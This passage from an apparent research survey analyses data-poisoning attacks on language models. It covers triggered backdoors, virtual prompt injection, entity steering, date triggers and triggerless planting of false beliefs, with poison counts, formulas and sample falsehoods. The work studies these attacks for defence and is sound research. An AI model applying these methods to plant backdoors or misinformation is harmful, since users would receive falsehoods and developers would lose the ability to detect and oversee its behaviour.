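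### What poisoned models write when nobody offers two answers

Asking a model to choose between two named answers does not show how often it would state the falsehood without being offered it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues had reviewers read what poisoned models wrote about medicine. The paper describes an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset that draws on sources from PubMed to the open web. For each targeted term in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, they used GPT-3.5 to write 5,000 articles that contradicted accepted medical guidance.

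They then trained a clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 31 billion tokens. In the poisoned models, false articles about one of the fields replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The researchers gave each model the opening of a sentence, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and let it continue. Clinical reviewers judged hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm without knowing which model had written them.

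The poisoned models produced more harmful content on the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, on other medical subjects. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding of a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. Most of those errors were due to the poison if the 4.8% is a difference in percentage points, but very few were if it is a relative increase.

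Either way, the poison did not reverse the models' default answers about vaccines, since the great majority of passages remained free of such errors. But these models chose their words partly at random, and a model that does this can state a falsehood even when a true answer is more likely. If it does so in 7% of answers, about one user in 14 receives the falsehood. This falls short of the triggerless goal of a high r(q) on every ordinary question, but it could still matter for a medical chatbot with many users.

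The poisoned text should be compared with the other text about vaccines, which is a small part of The Pile, rather than with all the medical literature in the corpus. This may explain why so little of it had a measurable effect. Some medical topics are also covered much less than others. The supplement to the medical study lists how often different terms occur in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. A false article about an uncommon drug would therefore have much less text to compete with.

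All of these falsehoods were synthetic, but Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts and two controls, one on corrected versions and one on neutral text. The posts amounted to 100 passages, or 1.76% of the training tokens.

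They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without mentioning the false claim. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. Across three repetitions of the training, the number of answers making the claim ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain.

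Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others kept the arrests but changed the figure to 133, 18 or 13. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |
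| 183 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 58.3% |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 66.7% |

The models had learned the number and the story as separate claims. The wording about arrests also displaced the correct account. Models trained on text about charges described the 24 people correctly in at least half of their answers, but models trained on text about arrests never did. A single misleading post can therefore contain several falsehoods, each competing with a different part of the truth.

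### How deeply does the model hold the new answer?

Poisoning may change a model's answers to direct questions much more than its answers in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 short false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The same models then played a guessing game, in which a fixed rule chose one of eight cities using their answers to yes-or-no questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on true statements.

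Slocum and colleagues had a much deeper effect on a model by using longer and more varied documents. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model usually applied a claim even in tasks that did not mention it. For the false cake-baking temperature, those tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Varying the documents made little difference when the model was asked direct questions but a large difference in tasks like these. This may help explain why the repetitive statements about capitals had so little effect on the game.

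The planted claims also mostly withstood challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, but this weakened the claims only slightly. The model also kept most of them through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test, giving a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. Early in training, the models studied by Churina and colleagues could also defend their new answers. One explained that helium's atomic number is 4 because its nucleus has four protons, when it has two.

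When Slocum and colleagues applied truth probes to the model's internal activity, the probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter test, on a smaller model, checked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the planted claims, since the probe may have detected a quirk of the synthetic documents.

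False claims were generally easier to plant when they were more plausible to begin with. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability the original model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, plausibility accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success between claims. For example, a false report that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a rival league was easier to plant than a false law of physics.

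A false answer can be plausible to a model even when the true one is well known. Churina and colleagues found that poisoning changed answers about common, concrete facts more than answers about specialized ones. One of the answers that changed most reliably was what hockey players hit, where the false passages replaced the puck with a ball. The correct answer is well known, but "ball" is also plausible.

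Models sometimes only partly adopted the least plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues studied a model trained on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

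## What if the trigger is the topic itself?

If an attacker wanted a model to misstate the size of Texas and used the topic itself, "Texas", as the trigger, every ordinary question about the state's size would contain the trigger. The model would then give the false answer to anyone who asked. That is also the goal of triggerless poisoning, so the two methods are the same in this case.

### From a random string to a whole subject

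Many attacks fall between using the topic itself as the trigger and using a trigger that nobody would type by accident. Let c be the share of ordinary questions about a topic that contain the attacker's cue. For a meaningless string such as "tq", c is practically 0. It is slightly higher for a rare phrase and can be substantial for an everyday one. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used the trigger "What do you think?", which many users would type without knowing it had any effect. A writing style, such as the Gen-Z slang in ToxScreen, might appear in a few percent of prompts.

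A date trigger is harder to place, because c changes with time. Hardly any prompt in 2026 contains the trigger "the year is 2027". From January 2027, a similar phrase could appear in every conversation if the developer adds the current date to each prompt.

When the trigger is a person and the falsehood is about that person, c is 1, its maximum. The attacker can still reach more prompts by choosing a wider topic, such as a whole subject.

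### Slanting any text that mentions a name

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an early attack triggered by a name. The goal was a model that summarizes news articles normally but gives a positive summary of any article that mentions a chosen name. The attacker would not need to write or alter the articles.

Their main method requires control of the training process. A second model scores the sentiment of the summarizer's output during training, which rewards positive sentiment when the name is present. Other terms in the objective keep the summaries accurate and discourage the slant when the name is absent. In a 140-million-parameter model trained on BBC articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name was present and was 40.3% when it was absent. A standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell only from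 41.7 to 40.2. The sentiment figures may somewhat overstate the effect, because the same classifier that guided the training also measured the results.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried an attack through data alone. They used the slanted model to write summaries, added 79,960 of them to the 204,045 genuine training examples, and trained a new model on the mixture. The new model gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time with the trigger and 43.3% without. The slant carried over at about half its original strength, although poisoned examples made up more than a quarter of the training data.

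The name's rarity made no consistent difference. "Twitter", "Mercedes" and the rarer "Mozilla" each raised the share of positive summaries by 28 to 29 percentage points, but "Studebaker" raised it by only 9. Invented names such as "Marsha Mellow" raised it by 22 to 28 points.

A summary can be slanted and still be true. In summarizing an article about a lion that had escaped from a South African park, the slanted model called the animal "a badass lion". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that their attack works only where several outputs are acceptable, because the model can then produce the one that suits the attacker. A question with a single correct answer has only one acceptable output. Their results therefore show that a name can work as a cue, but not that it can make a model misstate a fact.

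### Following an instruction that is not there

In a virtual prompt injection, the model answers questions on one topic as if they came with a hidden instruction. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, write the goal as

M(x) = the response to x + p, if x is about the topic; the response to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's request and p is the hidden instruction, for example to describe Joe Biden negatively. The poisoned examples pair ordinary requests about Biden with answers that another model wrote while following p. The examples don't include p, so the model trained on them has to learn its effect from the answers.

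The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions and responses, after replacing 520 of the examples with poisoned ones. The table shows the percentage of negative answers to new requests about each topic. The middle column is for a clean model given the instruction in its prompt.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, open instruction | Poisoned model |
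|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 |

Poisoning worked better than giving the small model the instruction directly. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the pretraining data contained so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was a relatively new topic.

The effect was mostly limited to the targeted topic. In the model poisoned against Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by 1.5 percentage points and those about Donald Trump by 0.5. The largest spillover was 5.3 points, for Google DeepMind in the model poisoned against OpenAI. In another experiment, the trigger was a whole subject, Python programming, and the poisoned model was meant to add a harmless line of code. It did so in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

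A side experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that this attack behaves more like triggerless poisoning, although they call it a backdoor. They kept the number of poisoned examples about Biden fixed, at 0.5% of the training data, and added varying numbers of clean examples about him. If the two kinds compete as in the previous section's formula, the slant should shrink in proportion to the poisoned share of the examples about Biden. The third column gives that prediction, calculated from the 44.5% they observed with no added clean examples. The calculation ignores the seven Alpaca instructions that already mentioned Biden.

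| Clean examples per poisoned example | Poisoned share of added Biden examples | Predicted negative answers | Observed negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 44.5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The match is close for such a simple formula. It was poorer for Python, because the extra line appeared only 1.2% of the time when there were twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In both cases, normal answers on the topic weakened the attack, whereas they would help an attacker who used a rare string as the trigger.

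### When the person discussed is the only cue

ToxScreen includes a more recent attack of this kind, which Hughes and colleagues call entity steering. The attack trains a model to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The researchers had Claude write 592 poisoned examples, including direct questions, comparisons, requests for recommendations and tangential mentions. The negativity can appear even when a question doesn't name Musk. When asked about Tesla's reliance on "gigafactories", one poisoned model complained about the owner's broken promises and erratic management.

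For the clean-paired examples, Hughes and colleagues used similar questions about other subjects, with neutral answers. They could not use the same questions with the trigger removed, because taking Musk out of a question about him makes it a different question.

They tested the models on 60 prompts that named Musk and 100 that did not. The success rates, given in the earlier table, were at least 55% on the first set and at most 3% on the second. This contrast is less informative than it looks because the judge counted only negativity towards Musk, so an answer that disparaged somebody else would not have raised the second figure. That figure also doesn't measure how often a clean model is negative about Musk when a prompt names him. Such baselines can be high. For example, Yan and colleagues' clean model was negative about Trump in 35.5% of answers. Their tests on neighbouring topics are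 better evidence that an attack of this kind can stay on its target.

It is also unclear whether topics make better cues than words. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic and word triggers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for an attacker who controls the whole training process. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. Two attacks with word triggers averaged 0.21 and 0.22, while virtual prompt injection, which is topic-based, averaged 0.37. But virtual prompt injection used training answers from the more capable GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2. Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's answers, with a topic as the cue, scored 0.21, no better than the word triggers. A third topic-based method, which trained the model to prefer a slanted answer to its usual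 one, averaged 0.29. None of the attacks made the model much more positive, perhaps because it was already positive about the topics.

### Cues the model infers for itself

The attacker does not fully control which prompts set off the behaviour, because a model can extend a trigger to cues absent from its training data. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the preference data used in post-training. Half of the poisoned examples carried the line "Current year: 2024" and half carried 2025, while clean examples carried 2022 or 2023. They then tested years that were not in the training data. The scores below are a reward model's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

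| Model | 2020–21 (unseen) | 2022–23 (clean) | 2024–25 (poisoned) | 2026–27 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 63 | 63 | 27 | 28–32 |
| Qwen 1.5, 14B | 63 | 63 | 18–19 | 19 |

Both models had apparently learned a rule such as "2024 or later" rather than two particular years. In a separate attack on truthfulness, the Llama model's rating fell from about 71 in the clean years to 53 in 2026 and 52 in 2027. These are general ratings, and the attack planted no particular falsehood. Still, they suggest that a date trigger could keep working in years the attacker never wrote about.

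Other triggers generalize much less. When Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with "What are your thoughts?", the Llama model's loss of helpfulness shrank from 48 points to 19, and with "How do you see it?" it shrank to 2. *ToxScreen*'s Biden trigger, by contrast, spread to other politicians. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that cited a section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 candidate phrases suggested a narrower rule. An attacker therefore can't assume that a model will learn a trigger as precisely or as broadly as intended.

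### How many of a million conversations?

The number of conversations that show a falsehood depends on how often the topic comes up as well as on the cue. If t is the share of conversations about the topic and s is the attack success rate when the cue is present, then

falsehoods per million conversations = 1,000,000 × t × c × s

Suppose the falsehood is about Joe Biden. Seven of Alpaca's 52,002 instructions mention him, or about 135 per million. A language model wrote those instructions, so the rate among real users could be very different. The other rates in the table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the attack always works when the cue is present (s = 1) and never works otherwise, and that the first three cues are as common in questions about Biden as in other prompts.

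| Cue | Conversations with the cue, per million | Conversations with the falsehood, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 0 | 0 |
| Rare phrase | 10 | 0.001 |
| Gen-Z style | 20,000 | 2.7 |
| "The year is 2027", added to every prompt from 2027 | 0, then 1,000,000 | 0, then 135 |
| Joe Biden | 135 | 135 |
| US politics | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row requires a broader falsehood that fits into any answer about US politics. The Gen-Z style is about 150 times as common as questions about Biden, yet it produces far fewer falsehoods, because the style and the topic have to occur together.

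These figures assume that the attack works every time the trigger appears and never without it. At the 44.5% success rate in Yan and colleagues' experiment, the Biden row falls from 135 to 60. Leakage, where the model states the falsehood without the trigger, matters more for rare triggers. If it happens in 1% of the Biden conversations that lack the trigger, it adds 1.3 conversations per million. That is about a thousand times as many as the rare phrase produces, so nearly everyone who saw the falsehood would have seen it without using the trigger.

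### Where to draw the line

One could call an attack triggered if its cue is unrelated to the false claim. By this test, "tq" and Gen-Z slang are triggers for a falsehood about Biden, but Biden's name is not. The test also separates attacks that genuine text about Biden hinders from those it doesn't. It likewise separates falsehoods that people can encounter by asking an ordinary question from those that require something extra in the prompt. The test is harder to apply to some cases, such as the spinning attack, where a company's name can change the tone of an article that is mostly about something else.

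It is better to report a falsehood's frequency alongside the type of attack than to define the type by frequency. Frequency is closer to what matters to users, but any threshold would be arbitrary, and an attack could cross it without any change to the model, as the date example shows. If the model tells everyone who asks the same falsehood about an obscure village, that falsehood might still appear only once in a million conversations, less often than the Gen-Z backdoor in the table.

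Researchers mostly classify attacks by the kind of cue, but they use the word "backdoor" both when the cue is particular words and when it is a topic. Das and colleagues distinguish "syntactic" triggers, made of particular words, from "semantic" ones, which depend on meaning, and they count virtual prompt injection as a semantically triggered backdoor. Yan and colleagues, who devised virtual prompt injection, say in a footnote that it is strictly a "targeted poisoning attack" and only loosely a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues separate the choice of which examples to poison from any change to their wording. In their scheme, the topic of a virtual prompt injection would determine which examples are poisoned, and the trigger would be the identity trigger, which makes no such change.

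*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, changes virtual prompt injection by inserting the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction, including instructions unrelated to OpenAI. The trigger is then an ordinary phrase rather than the topic, so a result for "virtual prompt injection" in one paper may not apply to the attack of the same name in another.

A useful test for a backdoor is whether the model can still give the true answer to an ordinary question about the same fact. Part of the confusion comes from testing instead for normal behaviour on other topics, which is less useful because almost any targeted falsehood would pass. A model that misstates the size of Texas to everyone may also answer normally about everything else, so one could say it has a backdoor triggered by questions about Texas. In virtual prompt injection and entity steering, any question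 about the topic contains the cue, so a falsehood planted in either way would be triggerless.

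## How much poisoned data does each method need?

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a training set, and the poison share is the fraction of the training data they make up. The difference matters because training sets keep growing. If an attack needs a share of 0.1%, the attacker has to supply 100 million tokens for a corpus of 100 billion and 10 billion tokens for a corpus of 10 trillion. If it needs a fixed count, a larger corpus doesn't make the attack harder, and may make it easier because the developer collects text from more places.

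### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out which quantity matters for a triggered backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

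The attack was meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. To detect this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by at least 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

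The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000, for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, although the larger models had by then been trained on far more clean text.

Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset a real dilution of the poisoned data by clean text. The extra runs with the two smaller models are evidence against this, because a fourfold change in clean data at a fixed model size made little difference. But the largest dataset was small by commercial standards, so applying the figure of 250 to a model trained on trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

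Zhang and colleagues had earlier looked for the smallest share of poisoned data needed to plant a similar gibberish backdoor. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and lowered the poisoned share in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The attack clearly worked at 0.001% and above, even after post-training. The threshold was therefore between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. For Souly and colleagues, it was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The two results agree well, but Zhang and colleagues could not have told whether the amount of poisoned data or its share mattered, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

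These figures refer to documents that reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who posts comments would have to do so on 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get 250 documents into that data.

### Which clean examples grew?

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of each batch, the group of examples that a model processes before it updates its weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and putting the same examples into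 fewer batches results in fewer of these updates.

They also started from three different points in pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. Four batches of pure poison produced a high attack success rate in each case, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not protect the model. But four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The amount of poison needed can therefore differ greatly between experiments, even when it doesn't depend on the amount of clean data in either.

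In fine-tuning, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. But the added examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers, which did not contradict the backdoor. The examples closest to contradicting it were refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the researchers always included as many of those as poisoned examples. Poisoned examples therefore made up half of the examples about harmful requests in every run, however small their share of the whole dataset.

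A test on GPT-3.5-turbo partly fills this gap. The model was again trained to switch to German, and all the clean examples were questions with English answers, similar to the poisoned ones apart from the trigger and the language. In each of three datasets, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore stayed nearly constant even though the number of clean examples grew a hundredfold.

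Even those examples lacked the trigger. They taught the model to answer in English when the trigger was absent, which is also what the attacker wanted. A clean example would directly oppose the backdoor only if it contained the trigger and still gave a normal answer. None of these experiments increased the number of such examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning was also only roughly constant. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under the formula for Llama, an 80% success rate takes about 11% more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. Under the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, it takes about 17% more. Their formula for pretraining does not include dataset size. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well.

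The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, made a much larger difference than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make a triggered backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to use obsolete 19th-century bird names when the user was called Michael. When the training data contained only 600 examples of this, at most 10% of the answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names raised this to 72% for one model and 77% for another. The rate stayed low for users with other names.

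They explain this with a formula for L, the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical apart from the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If the training data contains only poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, and the model mostly ties the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task break the link between task and behaviour because they contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

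As n grows, L approaches p / (p + c), which depends only on the poison count. Clarke and colleagues chose c = 1,500 for illustration. With that value, 500 poisoned examples give a limit of 0.25 and 5,000 give 0.77. In another of their experiments, the model was meant to answer Michael in German, and about 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones were enough for it to start doing so.

The formula leaves out some of their findings. Enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. It is unclear why Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening in pretraining, where most batches must also have contained no poisoned documents. Clarke and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to pretraining.

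### An attack that follows the share

The best-known evidence that the poisoned share of a dataset matters comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They used poisoned data to make models favour a chosen person, country or religion, with no trigger in the main experiments. To measure success, they asked each model 50 questions, such as what its favourite religion is, and counted how often it named the target. In a test on Gemma 3 with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases.

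This is what one would expect if the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. An attitude that can affect any answer is not learned on a separate set of prompts, so training on ordinary answers to ordinary requests moves the model back towards its usual behaviour. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the clean examples had no such effect on what the model did after the trigger.

The result from Draganov and colleagues is limited evidence about falsehoods, because naming a favourite religion is not a factual error and a poison share of 40% is far above anything an outsider could achieve in pretraining. The experiment on Joe Biden by Yan and colleagues is closer to a planted claim. Clean examples about Biden weakened that attack roughly in proportion, so its strength depended on the poisoned share of examples on the same topic.

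### How much text does one false claim take?

Slocum and colleagues measured how much text it takes to make a model accept a single false claim. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents about the claim, each about 500 tokens long. The model typically began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it gave the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible claims. Its acceptance of the least plausible claims continued to rise with more documents.

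Repeating documents could partly make up for having fewer different ones. The researchers used fewer documents and repeated them more often, keeping the number of training steps fixed. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of different documents substantially without weakening the effect. For one implausible claim, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's acceptance of the claim from 80% to 50%.

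Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents, probably about 4 million tokens, for each of the single-claim models in their November 2026 study. They also tried 1, 10, 100 and 500 documents per claim when training a model to accept any statement placed in a special part of its prompt. They found little benefit beyond 100, but they tested the model on statements that were not in its training data, so the result doesn't show that 100 documents are enough to plant a claim.

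The pretraining attacks used much more poisoned data in total, but the difference is smaller per claim. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens to cover 100 claims, half of them factual and half about products, for an average of one million tokens per claim. They do not state how they divided the tokens. They report seven poisoning settings in total, which matches four attacks at 0.1% plus the gibberish attack at three lower shares. The factual and product claims therefore seem to have shared one set of models and the same 100 million tokens.

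If the poisoned tokens were divided evenly, each claim received 1 million, or 0.001% of the training data. A typical poisoned dialogue was a one-sentence question with a one-sentence answer, perhaps 40 tokens with its formatting. Each claim would then have about 25,000 dialogues, with each of the 40 training questions appearing about 600 times.

In their medical study, Alber and colleagues used between 155 million and 310 million tokens of poisoned text to attack a whole field such as neurosurgery, and 1 million for a smaller attack on vaccines. The table puts these amounts in common units. The vaccine row covers misinformation on a topic, not one claim.

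| Source | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 420,000 | 0.00016–0.007% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 1 million | 0.001% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One comparison | No | About 1 million | About 0.001% |
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | No | 1 million | 0.001% |
| Slocum and colleagues | One detailed claim | No | 1–5 million | About 50% |
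| Tian and Rizoiu | Arson arrests | No | 4,500 | 1.76% |

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 0.1% for false beliefs is over 600 times the smallest share in the first row, but in tokens per claim the difference is two- to threefold. The comparison is still rough, because Souly and colleagues searched for the smallest amount that worked, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried only one amount for beliefs, so less might have been enough. On the other hand, the gibberish attacks succeeded almost completely, while the attacks on beliefs and medical advice changed only some of the answers.

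The last row is an outlier, partly because Tian and Rizoiu used a small training run in which 100 passages made up a noticeable part of the text. Their experiment on capital cities shows that the effect can rise steeply with the number of false statements. With 500 per country, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but with 1,000 they preferred the false one every time. Statements like "The capital of France is Berlin" are only about seven tokens long, so even 1,000 of them are very little text compared with the other experiments.

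### A toy model of the opposition

The toy model from the earlier sections gives a reason why the count is fixed. Suppose clean text holds b, the model's ordinary leaning, at −3.2, so r is 0.04 without the trigger. Each triggered example with a false answer raises w, the trigger's effect, by η(1 − r), where η is the step size. With the trigger present, r reaches 0.96 after about 31/η such examples, regardless of the size of the corpus.

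Replacing a better-known fact takes only slightly more data. If r starts at 0.0001, the attacker needs about 37/η examples, a fifth more, because the steps are largest while the false answer is still improbable. The formula also implies that a larger step size reduces the count. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate reduced the count by a factor of 4.5, a weaker effect than the formula implies.

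A cruder toy model is enough for triggerless poisoning. It assumes that every statement of a fact has equal weight and that the false answer becomes the default when false statements outnumber true ones. The table covers one fact that the corpus states 10,000 times and another that it states 40 times. It shows how many poisoned documents an attacker needs if each makes one false statement and the corpus grows without changing its composition. The last column assumes that a triggered falsehood takes 250 documents, the same number as triggered gibberish, and that the trigger never occurs in clean text.

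| Size of corpus | Well-known fact, no trigger | Obscure fact, no trigger | Either fact, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,001 | 41 | 250 |
| 10 times larger | 100,001 | 401 | 250 |
| 100 times larger | 1,000,001 | 4,001 | 250 |

In the original corpus, changing the obscure fact takes less poisoned data without a trigger than with one. This advantage comes from the data void, and it disappears once the fact appears in the corpus more than about 250 times. Whether a topic is a data void therefore depends on the corpus, and a topic can stop being one as more genuine text about it appears.

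The model exaggerates in both directions. It sets no minimum number of documents for learning a claim, so it implies that a single document could plant a falsehood that nothing contradicts. In practice, a language model that has read one sentence once will often fail to recall it. A more realistic requirement is the number of documents needed to learn the claim or to outnumber those stating the truth, whichever is larger. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that learning a detailed claim can take thousands of documents, at least with their fine-tuning method.

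The model also assumes that the number of true statements grows with the corpus. That is reasonable if the developer takes a larger sample of the same web, but wrong if the original corpus already contained every page about the fact, or if the developer adds mostly computer code or text in other languages. For example, a village with 40 web pages about it may still have 40 in a corpus ten times the size. The attacker would then need the same number of false statements, but they would make up a tenth as large a share of the corpus.

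A data void can also increase the amount of text an attacker has to place for a triggered backdoor. When few genuine pages state the true answer, little prevents the triggered examples from raising r on ordinary prompts too. The attacker may then have to add clean-paired examples, which the column of 250s doesn't include.

### Constant for triggers, proportional for beliefs?

Souly and colleagues' results seem to suggest that a triggered backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents, while Draganov and colleagues' results seem to suggest that a false belief needs a constant share of the corpus. But the two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the stage of training and the measure of success as well as in the use of a trigger, so comparing them cannot show that the trigger is responsible for the difference.

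Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, which used no trigger, are evidence against the second half. An earlier section listed the results by poison share, and the table below lists some of them by number of poisoned tokens. It assumes that every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, as the smallest and largest did.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison share | Increase in preference (points) |
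|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

The effect follows the count of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, the increase was similar in two models even though their shares differed tenfold. At a constant share of 0.001%, the increase ranged from 3 to 11 points. The larger models may have compensated for the lower share by learning more from each example, which also complicates Souly and colleagues' main experiment. Still, if a constant count across model sizes is evidence that triggered backdoors depend on count, these results are evidence that some triggerless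 attacks do too.

Slocum and colleagues found further support when they trained a smaller model on 8,000 documents about a false claim and mixed in ordinary web text. The web text reduced the poisoned share of the training data without contradicting the claim. It weakened the claim's trace in the model's internal activity on unrelated text, but the model accepted the claim as much as it did without the web text.

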